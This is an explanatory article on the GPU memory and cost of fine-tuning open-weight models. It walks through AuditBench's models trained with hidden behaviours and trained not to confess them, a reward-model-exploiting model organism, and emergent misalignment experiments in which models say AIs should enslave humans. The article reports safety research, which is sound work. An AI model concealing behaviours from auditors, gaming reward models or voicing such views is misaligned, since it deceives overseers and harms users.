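# GPU memory and cost of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on open-weight models

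## What fills GPU memory during training, and how the bill is worked out

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already been trained for general use. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, have trained parameters that anyone can download and train further. This training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. The amount of memory needed determines how many GPUs an experimenter must have at the same time, and the amount of arithmetic determines how long they must run.

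AI safety researchers have several reasons to train models themselves instead of prompting a stronger commercial one. Some study training itself, for instance whether a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Others need a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault, so that they can check whether an auditing method finds the fault. Researchers who have the weights can also inspect the model's internal activity and repeat the experiment years later from exactly the same starting point. Companies offer fine-tuning for some closed models, but they choose the training method, may refuse harmful training data, keep the resulting weights and can retire the model. Apart from the hardware, the drawback of open weights is that a finding may not carry over to the closed models that most people use.

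### One step of training

A language model consists of numbers called parameters or weights, most of them arranged in large matrices. A "7B" model has seven billion. The memory they take depends on the number format. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, a 16-bit number 2, an 8-bit number 1 and a 4-bit number half a byte. The two common 16-bit formats are fp16 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16, but with less precision. Seven billion parameters in either format take 14 gigabytes (GB), counting a gigabyte as a billion bytes. A GPU with that much memory plus some working space can generate text with the model.

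Training takes much more memory. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), goes through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weight matrices and passes the result on, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that followed. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This calculation uses the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, so they have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches their layer.

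Finally the optimizer changes the weights. Most language-model training uses Adam or its close variant AdamW. For a weight w with gradient g, Adam maintains two running averages, m and v:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1 (usually 0.9 and 0.999), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full algorithm also corrects m and v for starting at zero. Dividing by √v gives every weight a step of roughly similar size, whatever the scale of its gradients, which is a large part of why Adam works well on language models. But the GPU has to hold two extra numbers, m and v, for every weight throughout the run.

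### Sixteen bytes per parameter

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on saving memory in training, sets out the breakdown of memory use that most later estimates follow. It assumes mixed precision, where the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which GPUs multiply much faster, while the optimizer uses 32-bit numbers. Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, then requires the following:

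| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | 7B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB | 280 GB | 1,620 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB | 560 GB | 3,240 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 112 GB | 1,120 GB | 6,480 GB |

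The 32-bit copy and the two averages make up the optimizer state, which accounts for three quarters of the total. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up 3 GB, but training it requires at least 24 GB. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 1,120 GB for Llama 3.1 70B.

The second copy of the weights, stored in 32 bits, prevents rounding from erasing small updates. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.00001 per step. That is less than half the gap, so rounding would restore the weight's previous value, and a thousand such steps could leave it unchanged. In 32 bits the small steps add up, and the software then rounds the result to 16 bits for the next forward pass.

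The calculations below use the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, as their unit. A standard server holds eight H100s, for a total of 640 GB. The 7B model therefore needs two GPUs. The 70B model would completely fill fourteen, so in practice it needs two servers, which leaves about 10 GB on each GPU for everything else. The 405B model needs 81 GPUs, and therefore eleven servers, with about 6 GB to spare per GPU. These figures assume sharding, which splits the weights, gradients and optimizer state across GPUs. In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy, so adding GPUs frees no memory on any of them.

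The most popular way to reduce these totals is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the downloaded weights and trains two small matrices for each weight matrix. The model adds the product of the two small matrices to that weight matrix. By Zhu and colleagues' figures, LoRA reduces the memory needed to train the 70B model to 142 GB.

### Which choices change the sixteen

The figure of 16 bytes per parameter depends on settings that papers do not always report. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, counts 14 GB for the weights of a 7B model and 56 GB for the two averages, and treats the 32-bit copy as something only some set-ups have. Dropping the copy saves a quarter of the total. 8-bit optimizers shrink each average to about one byte per parameter, plus a few scaling constants that the table ignores. Some software uses more memory because it accumulates gradients in 32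 bits.

| Set-up | Bytes per parameter | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients in 32 bits | 18 | 126 GB |
| Standard mixed precision | 16 | 112 GB |
| No 32-bit copy of the weights | 12 | 84 GB |
| Adam's averages in 8 bits | 10 | 70 GB |
| Averages in 8 bits, no 32-bit copy | 6 | 42 GB |

So full fine-tuning of a 7B model on a single 80 GB card is possible, and a paper that reports it does not contradict the 16-byte rule. But dropping the 32-bit copy brings back the rounding problem, unless the software rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that small steps are preserved on average. Rajbhandari and colleagues also caution that optimizers that keep coarser statistics may lose some convergence guarantees. Another option is to move the optimizer state, unchanged, to the server's ordinary memory. This is slow, and the same paper cites work in which transfers to and from the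 GPU took up to half of the training time.

Storing everything in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes per parameter, and is the default in a memory estimator that the software company Red Hat published in March 2026. The weights and gradients take 4 bytes each and the two averages take 8 together, with no second copy of the weights. This probably explains the popular rule of thumb that fine-tuning needs four times the memory of the model itself, which the University of Virginia's *Selecting a GPU for Fine-Tuning* takes from a Hugging Face calculator. For a model in 32 bits, the rule gives 16 bytes per parameter. But most open-weight models come as 16-bit files, and for a 14 GB file the rule gives 56 GB, half of what standard mixed precision requires.

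### What the sixteen leaves out

Activation memory grows with the amount of text in a batch, so it can't be calculated as a fixed number of bytes per parameter, and it can exceed everything else. In the GPT-2 example, a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each produced some 60 GB of activations, against 24 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state. The usual remedy is activation checkpointing, in which the GPU keeps only some of the activations and recomputes the others when the backward pass needs them. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that this cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but added 33% more computation.

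Two smaller items, temporary buffers and fragmentation, cause many of the crashes that a hand calculation would not predict. Training software gathers gradients into temporary buffers, which can take 6 GB for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Memory also fragments as tensors of different sizes are allocated and freed, until no single free block is large enough for the next request. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with over 30% of it still free.

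Red Hat's estimator allows for this by multiplying its subtotal by up to 1.3. Its worked example, Granite 3.3 2B on two 48 GB GPUs, roughly shows the proportions on a small job. Each GPU holds 18.8 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer state, 2.5 GB of activations, and 4.0 GB of outputs (the scores for every token in the vocabulary, which can take up a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large). The total estimate is 27.9 GB per GPU, or 33.0 GB at the upper end. The 16-byte rule accounts for about two thirds of the expected figure, so a run given only that much memory will usually fail.

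### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts and answers that the researcher supplies. Each training step raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens in those answers.

Preference optimization trains on pairs or labels that mark which answers are better. Each step makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares these likelihoods with those from a frozen copy of the original model. The copy adds 2 bytes per parameter if it is kept in GPU memory during training.

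In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers or acts in a software environment, and a program or another model scores the result. Each complete answer or session is called a rollout, and training makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Nobody has to write a correct answer in advance, but the GPUs must generate text as well as train on it, and generation often takes longer than training.

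### From operations to GPU-hours

The bill for rented GPUs follows a simple formula:

cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. To estimate how many a run will take, practitioners count about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. The forward pass takes 2, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. The backward pass takes 4 more, 2 to compute the weight's gradient and 2 to compute the gradient that the layer below needs. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another in the attention layers, which are a small share of the total for short texts but a large share for very long ones. For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the operation count includes only the parameters used for each token, but all the parameters must be held in memory.

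Take a 7B model and 10 million tokens of training text, which might be 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, seen once:

6 × 7 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

An H100 can in theory perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but no training run reaches that rate. Utilization is the share of this peak that goes into the operations counted above, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-configured run on one server. At 40%, or about 396 trillion operations per second, the job takes 1,060 seconds, which is about 18 minutes on one GPU, or 0.3 GPU-hours.

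Utilization is the least certain number in this calculation. Rajbhandari and colleagues measured about 5 trillion operations per second per GPU, less than 5% of the hardware's peak, when they used an older method to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers. Their own system reached over 38 trillion on the same type of GPU with a 100-billion-parameter model. At 5% utilization, the 18-minute estimate would become 2.4 hours. Activation checkpointing also lowers utilization, though by less, because the repeated computation takes time and does not count as useful.

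### What a GPU-hour costs

Late in 2026, renting an H100 cost between about $2.70 and $3.50 an hour, depending on the source and the type of price measured. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, a post for the rental company Massed Compute, gives a list price of $2.73 on October 8. About a week later, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers. Evidently many customers pay less than the typical advertised rate. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the most recent figure, an implied price of $2.95 on November 28, but does not explain how it was derived.

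It is unclear whether GPU rental prices are rising or falling. That last article reports that the H100's price rose 2.1% in a week, while the price of the H200, a version with more memory, rose 14.7% to $6.88. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Because a more precise price would mean little, **every dollar figure from here on assumes $3 per H100-hour**. Cost is proportional to price, so a reader with a better quote can scale the results.

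Consumer cards are far cheaper. On December 3, 2026, Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental* (2026) listed the RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, at $0.17 to $0.22 an hour. A 48 GB variant of the newer RTX 4090, with twice the standard memory, was about $0.46 per card when rented in sets of four. These prices are only a rough guide, because the index also lists an H200 at $0.50, which is hard to reconcile with $6.88 a few days earlier. Full fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes all 24 GB of a card's memory before counting activations. The same card can hold the frozen 16-bit weights of a 7B model with 10 GB to spare, which is why people mostly use such cards for LoRA.

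At $3 per GPU-hour, the 0.3 GPU-hours of the worked example cost about 90 cents. Even at 5% utilization, the run would cost $7. The weights, gradients and optimizer state take 112 GB, which does not fit on one H100. Two H100s would in principle finish in 9 minutes for the same 90 cents, but the actual bill will be higher because it includes the time spent downloading the model, fixing crashes and testing the result. Renting an eight-GPU server for an hour costs $24, nearly all of it for time the formula does not include.

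The gap persists at larger sizes. Training a 70B model on the same 10 million tokens would take about 3 GPU-hours, or $9, but it needs two servers, which cost $48 an hour. A 405B model would take 17 GPU-hours, or $51. Its memory requires eleven servers, whose 88 GPUs cost $264 an hour, so leaving them idle for an hour while someone looks for a bug costs five times as much as the training.

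## Adapters on a 70-billion-parameter model: AuditBench

Full fine-tuning of a 70B model takes two servers, mostly to hold gradients and optimizer state. Freezing the model and training a small adapter beside it avoids nearly all of that memory use, which makes it affordable to train dozens of large models for one study. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to test methods for finding problems that a model's own answers don't reveal. Their main results use Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

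### The 56 models

Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost every conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Every model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 6,000 chat transcripts, half demonstrating the behaviour and half containing ordinary conversations to keep the model normal elsewhere. They trained the other version on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Although these documents only describe the behaviour, the model adopts it when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

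Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on 9%. They therefore added a round of training against confession, using one of two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on conversations from which another model had removed the admissions. The second was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a form of preference optimization that learns from unpaired good and bad examples. The original confessions served as the bad examples. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of installing them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

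All of this training used LoRA at rank 64 with batches of 8 examples. The learning rate was 0.00002, or half that for KTO. The training against confession used a new adapter while the first stayed frozen, and the finished model uses the sum of the two. AuditBench doesn't report the scaling constant α or name the GPUs, so the hardware has to be worked out from the method.

### How LoRA works

Take one weight matrix W with n rows and k columns, which turns an input x of k numbers into n outputs. Full fine-tuning changes all nk entries. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction:

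W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and k columns, and B has n rows and r columns. The rank r is small, so A and B together have far fewer entries than W. For each token, the software computes Wx. Separately, A compresses x to r numbers and B expands those to n numbers. The software multiplies these n numbers by α/r and adds them to Wx. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the original.

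The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r keeps that strength roughly steady when the rank changes. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites work that recommends setting α to 2r. In the study's 3,000 experiments, the learning rate affected results more than any other setting. After training, the experimenter can add BA to W once, and the model then runs at its original speed.

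The drawback is that BA can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 at rank 64, LoRA trains about 1 million numbers instead of 67 million. That may or may not be enough for a given experiment. The insecure-code experiment in the next case allows a comparison, because researchers ran it with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Memory for one layer and for the whole model

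By the 16-byte rule, full fine-tuning needs 16nk bytes for the matrix W. Under LoRA, W needs only its 2 bytes per entry, because a frozen weight has no gradient, no 32-bit copy and no running averages. The matrices A and B have r(n + k) entries between them, and each of those still needs all 16 bytes:

full fine-tuning: 16nk bytes

LoRA: 2nk + 16r(n + k) bytes

For the 8,192-by-8,192 matrix, full fine-tuning takes 1,074 MB, while training a rank-16 adapter takes 138 MB, of which the adapter accounts for 4 MB. The saving can approach a factor of eight but never reach it, because the frozen weights stay in memory.

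Zhu and colleagues give the LoRA formula as 2nk + 32r(n + k), which counts the adapter twice. For Llama 3.1 70B at rank 16, their formula would give about 147 GB, but they report 142 GB, which is closer to the 143 GB from the formula above. They also put the adapter at 0.39% of the frozen weights for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, but this counts only one of the adapter's two small matrices. The correct figure is 0.78%. Neither error matters much at rank 16, but at rank 256 the doubled term would add 53 GB to the estimate for a 70B model.

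Llama 70B has 80 layers with seven weight matrices each, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. Adding up n + k over all these matrices gives 12.9 million adapter parameters per unit of rank. At rank 16, the adapter has 207 million parameters and needs 3.3 GB during training, in addition to 140 GB for the frozen weights. At AuditBench's rank of 64, it has 828 million parameters and needs 13.3 GB, which brings the total with the frozen weights to 153 GB.

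This calculation assumes adapters on all seven matrices, and the released files support that assumption. The adapter file for auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, which the team published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is 3.31 GB, the size of 828 million parameters at 4 bytes each.

LoRA does not remove the activations, which can take far more memory than the adapter. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) measured a 7B model on one short batch. The adapter's weights took 26 MB, while the gradients passing through its inputs took 567 MB. Activation checkpointing cut the memory for those gradients to 18 MB per text, so it saves much more memory than lowering the rank. On Llama 70B, keeping one 16-bit vector per layer takes 1.3 MB per token, or 2.6 GB for a text of 2,000 tokens.

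With two H100s (160 GB in total), AuditBench's set-up would have about 3 GB per GPU left for activations and everything else, which is too little to rely on. A realistic minimum is four H100s, the number Zhu and colleagues used for their 70B tests. Four cost $12 an hour, compared with $48 for the two servers that full fine-tuning needs.

LoRA saves less time than memory. In theory it needs about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, because the backward pass can skip the gradients of the frozen weights. But the GPU must also read and write large activations for the two small adapter matrices. When Zhu and colleagues timed a single 4,096-by-4,096 layer, multiplication by the frozen matrix took only about 60% of the time, and the adapter took the rest. By those figures, a LoRA layer takes about 12% longer than the same layer under full fine-tuning. The overhead should be proportionally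 smaller for wider matrices, such as Llama 70B's, because the main multiplication grows faster than the extra work. Zhu and colleagues also wrote software that made their LoRA layers 1.27 times as fast on average. When training is spread over many GPUs, LoRA also leaves them fewer gradients to exchange, as He and colleagues point out. The cost estimates below conservatively assume 6 operations per parameter per token.

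### QLoRA: storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

With LoRA, the frozen weights make up over 90% of the memory that AuditBench's models need before activations. QLoRA, by Dettmers and colleagues, combines three techniques to compress these weights to about 4 bits each and train a 16-bit adapter on top.

The 4-bit format, NormalFloat (NF4), has only 16 possible values. Trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution around zero, so NF4 spaces its values more closely near zero, and each stands for about the same number of weights. Evenly spaced values would waste several of the 16 on sizes that rarely occur. The software divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest absolute value, and stores the nearest of the 16 values for each weight. Dettmers and colleagues compared formats by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Averaged over models of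 up to 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 34.3 with 4-bit integers, 29.5 with the better of two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats, and 27.4 with NF4.

Each block also needs its scaling constant. At 32 bits for every 64 weights, the constants add half a bit per weight. Double quantization compresses the constants themselves to 8 bits, in groups of 256 that share one 32-bit constant:

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

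The total is 4.127 bits, or 0.516 bytes, per weight, so 70 billion weights take 36 GB.

The remaining technique, the paged optimizer, handles brief peaks in memory use but does not lower normal use. When a long text would otherwise crash the run, the system moves the adapter's optimizer state to the server's ordinary memory and brings it back for the update.

Each time the forward or backward pass reaches a 4-bit matrix, the software converts it to bfloat16, multiplies, and discards the converted copy. QLoRA therefore does all the multiplications that LoRA does, plus the conversions. It reduces the number of GPUs that a run needs but is unlikely to reduce the GPU-hours.

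### The three methods side by side

The table gives the memory for weights, gradients and optimizer state, with rank-16 adapters on every matrix inside the layers. It uses the shapes of Meta's Llama models at each size. The hardware listed is the smallest that can hold all of this with some memory left over for short texts.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 112 GB: two H100s | 15 GB: one 24 GB card | 4 GB: one 8 GB card |
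| 70B | 1,120 GB: two servers of eight H100s | 143 GB: two H100s | 39 GB: one 48 GB card |
| 405B | 6,480 GB: eleven servers | 820 GB: two servers | 219 GB: three H100s |

The QLoRA column underestimates memory the most. Software usually keeps the tables that translate between tokens and vectors in 16 bits, which adds about 3 GB for Llama 70B. For a 7B model, Dettmers and colleagues measured 5.0 GB for the compressed weights alone, compared with 3.6 GB from the formula. Still, they trained a 65B chatbot on one 48 GB GPU in 24 hours. With AuditBench's rank of 64, a 70B model would need about 52 GB, which is too much for a 48 GB GPU but fits easily on a single H100.

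Published estimates of the saving depend on the baseline. Dettmers and colleagues start from "more than 780 GB" for full fine-tuning of a 65B model, which is 12 bytes per parameter and omits the 32-bit copy of the weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) repeats the original LoRA paper's report that memory for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 350 GB is exactly 2 bytes per parameter, matching the formula for frozen weights. But the 1.2 TB is only about 7 bytes per parameter, so the reported saving is much smaller than the formula's factor of nearly eight.

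### Does a 4-bit base change the results?

Dettmers and colleagues concluded in 2023 that QLoRA matches both 16-bit LoRA and full fine-tuning, though the evidence for the two comparisons differs in strength. On two standard collections of language tasks, they ran full fine-tuning themselves on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the scores were nearly identical. For an 11-billion-parameter model, the one full fine-tuning score they list is 62.0, against 60.9 for QLoRA. They also fully fine-tuned a 7B Llama model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. LoRA fell short of that result with adapters on just two of the attention matrices, then the standard practice, and matched it only with adapters on every matrix in each layer.

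On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the QLoRA paper compared QLoRA only with 16-bit LoRA, using models from 7B to 65B. QLoRA averaged 53.1% and 16-bit LoRA 53.0%, but individual pairs of runs differed by up to 1.4 points in either direction.

Recent evidence is limited. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) reports no loss of performance from fine-tuning 4-bit models, but question-answering scores are a poor measure of hidden behaviour. The method is still in use. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to predicting what proteins do.

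AuditBench would be a demanding test for a 4-bit base because several of its auditing tools read the model's activations, which shift slightly when the weights are rounded. One of these tools uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features. Another team had trained them on the original Llama 3.3 70B. Whether the shift matters to such a tool can't be determined from a multiple-choice score. An experimenter using QLoRA for this kind of study can check by repeating one or two runs on a 16-bit base, which costs very little at AuditBench's scale.

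### What the GPU bill leaves out

This estimate assumes 500 tokens per synthetic document, 1,000 per transcript and 40% utilization. Training a 70B model on 40,000 documents, or 20 million tokens, would then take 5.9 GPU-hours and cost $18. Training on 6,000 transcripts would cost about $5. Installing all 14 behaviours both ways would take about 108 GPU-hours and cost $320. The 56 runs that train against confession would add about $100 if each used 2,000 transcripts, bringing the total to about $420, or a day and a half on four H100s. Utilization with batches of 8 may well be lower, but even if training took three times as long, it would cost less than $1,300.

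Generating the data probably cost more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, wrote 40,000 documents for each behaviour, or 560,000 in all. At 500 tokens each, that is 280 million tokens, which would cost $1,120 at the list price of $4 per million output tokens. The transcripts needed larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated test scenarios, planned the conversations and played the user, while a version of Claude Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing played PRISM-4. Anthropic does not sell that version, so an outside team would need a substitute that would act out harmful behaviour.

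The audits were larger still. In each one, an investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations per model for each of 13 tool configurations:

16 × 56 × 13 = 11,648 investigations

These produced about 291 million tokens, which cost about $1,460 at Haiku 4.5's list price of $5 per million. That figure excludes the cost of the text the agent read, the models that graded its guesses, and the GPUs that ran the audited models. Running the audited models on four H100s for a week would cost $2,016, nearly five times the estimate for training.

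All 56 models share one base, so a server can load the 140 GB of frozen weights once and switch between adapters. The 56 adapters take up 185 GB of disk space at 3.3 GB each, while 56 complete models would take almost 8 TB.

Mistakes also add to the cost. After the first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some models continued past their own answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of 11,060 transcripts, and almost all of the affected transcripts came from models trained with KTO. The cause was an error in the KTO data, where the text to imitate was a user's message in an average of 11.2% of training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment in the paper, which cost more than the retraining.

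Cheap adapters can make many more training runs possible, as later work built on AuditBench shows. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that makes other fine-tuned models describe their hidden behaviours. They first built 682 models with known behaviours to train it on, and they list this upfront cost among the method's limitations. An investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench investigations, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. However, the best existing tool reaches 58.0% in the corrected AuditBench results, so the adapter's lead may be smaller.

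### How the training method changed the findings

The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model it was auditing. Averaged across tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations when the model had learned from documents and then had supervised training against confession, but in 22.2% when the model had learned from transcripts and then had KTO. All these models are rank-64 LoRAs on the same base, so the gap comes from the training data and objective rather than from any difference between adapters and full fine-tuning.

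The ranking of the tools changed too. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or alter the model's activations raised the average success rate to 46.9%, from 40.2% with ordinary chat alone. On models trained with KTO, the same tools made the investigator slightly worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points when the models had first been trained on documents and 3.8 points when they had first been trained on transcripts. A team that built only the easiest group would have saved about $150 of GPU time, but it would have concluded that interpretability tools help auditors and missed the drop on the KTO models.

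Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had faced a similar choice with the same base model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. They used LoRA at rank 256, which means 3.3 billion trained parameters and 53 GB of memory in addition to the frozen weights. Anthropic had used reinforcement learning for part of the original training, but Sheshadri and Gupta's team used DPO instead because reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure. They also tried supervised fine-tuning alone, which is simpler. The DPO model exploited flaws that they had deliberately left out of its training examples, but the supervised model did not. Supervised fine-tuning alone would have given them a model that had learned a list of habits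 but showed little sign of the general objective that auditors were supposed to find.

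## The same insecure-code experiment with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

All 56 AuditBench models are LoRAs, so they cannot show whether full fine-tuning would have produced different behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared the two methods in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, a study of emergent misalignment. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with each method, and only the LoRA models became noticeably misaligned.

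This matters because much of the field works with adapters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open-weight models and thirteen harmful datasets, with rank-32 LoRA and one seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust the effect is, uses LoRA ranks 1 and 32 on a 14B model.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported the original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But on subjects unrelated to programming, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave harmful advice. On a set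 of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

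The effect is usually much weaker in open-weight models. Betley and colleagues found that 4.7% of answers from the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters. A comparison of training methods at 32 billion parameters therefore has to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

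### The two set-ups

Drake and Eberstadt used the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B because the Coder base model tends to answer everything with code. They trained both the base model and the instruct version, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained each on either Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure examples or, as a control, 6,000 secure ones. All runs used the same prompt template and went through the data once.

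The LoRA runs put rank-32 adapters on every linear layer. By the 16-byte rule, the memory before activations is:

full fine-tuning: 32 billion × 16 bytes = 512 GB

LoRA: 32 billion × 2 bytes + 268 million × 16 bytes = 68 GB

The frozen weights account for 64 GB of the LoRA total. Drake and Eberstadt sharded full fine-tuning over eight H100s, the most they had access to. This left about 16 GB per GPU for everything else, and 32B was the largest model size they could practically train both ways. The LoRA runs used a single GB10, the chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer, which has 128 GB of memory.

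If the examples average 400 tokens, one run takes about 0.3 H100-hours at 40% utilization and costs about $1. In practice, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports 20 to 75 minutes per run for similar rank-32 training on one H100 or H200, which would cost $1 to $4 at the H100 price. Full fine-tuning needs the whole eight-GPU server, which costs $24 an hour.

To test each model, Drake and Eberstadt sampled 800 answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another Qwen model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The percentages below are shares of all answers, including incoherent ones.

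### What each method produced

| Model and method | Misaligned after insecure code | Difference from secure code, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, LoRA | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruct, full fine-tuning | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base, LoRA | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Base, full fine-tuning | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

Both LoRA intervals exclude zero, while both full fine-tuning intervals include it. The percentages match four runs of 800 answers each. For the instruct model, that would mean 109 of 3,200 answers were misaligned under LoRA and 11 of 3,200 under full fine-tuning.

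Drake and Eberstadt also looked for a difference inside the models. They subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones, and they call the resulting direction in activation space the misalignment persona. When they added this direction to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining with the source model, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction.

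They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the shift in each fine-tuned model's activations aligned with this direction. A value of 1 means the shift was exactly along the direction, 0 means it was unrelated, and −1 means it was exactly opposite. After LoRA, the cosine was +0.11 in the instruct model and +0.15 in the base model. After full fine-tuning, it was −0.10 in the instruct model and −0.07 in the base model.

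Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the instruct model away from the persona by −0.065 on average over four seeds, close to the −0.073 for insecure code, so the security holes account for little of that shift. LoRA's positive shift on insecure code does depend on them, because LoRA on secure code gave a value near zero. Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from LoRA models, which could favour LoRA in this comparison, but the positive shift was consistent across five seeds.

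### Higher ranks and openly harmful data

If LoRA causes misalignment because it trains so few parameters, a higher rank should reduce it. Drake and Eberstadt tested four ranks on insecure code, with one seed each:

| Rank | Trained parameters | Adapter memory | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 0.1 GB | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 67 million | 1.1 GB | 7.4% | 10.9% |
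| 32 | 268 million | 4.3 GB | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 537 million | 8.6 GB | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The shift toward the persona also shrank, from +0.17 at rank 1 to +0.05 at rank 64, but it stayed positive, whereas under full fine-tuning it turned negative. On the 7B and 14B models, no more than about 2% of answers in the same test were misaligned at any rank.

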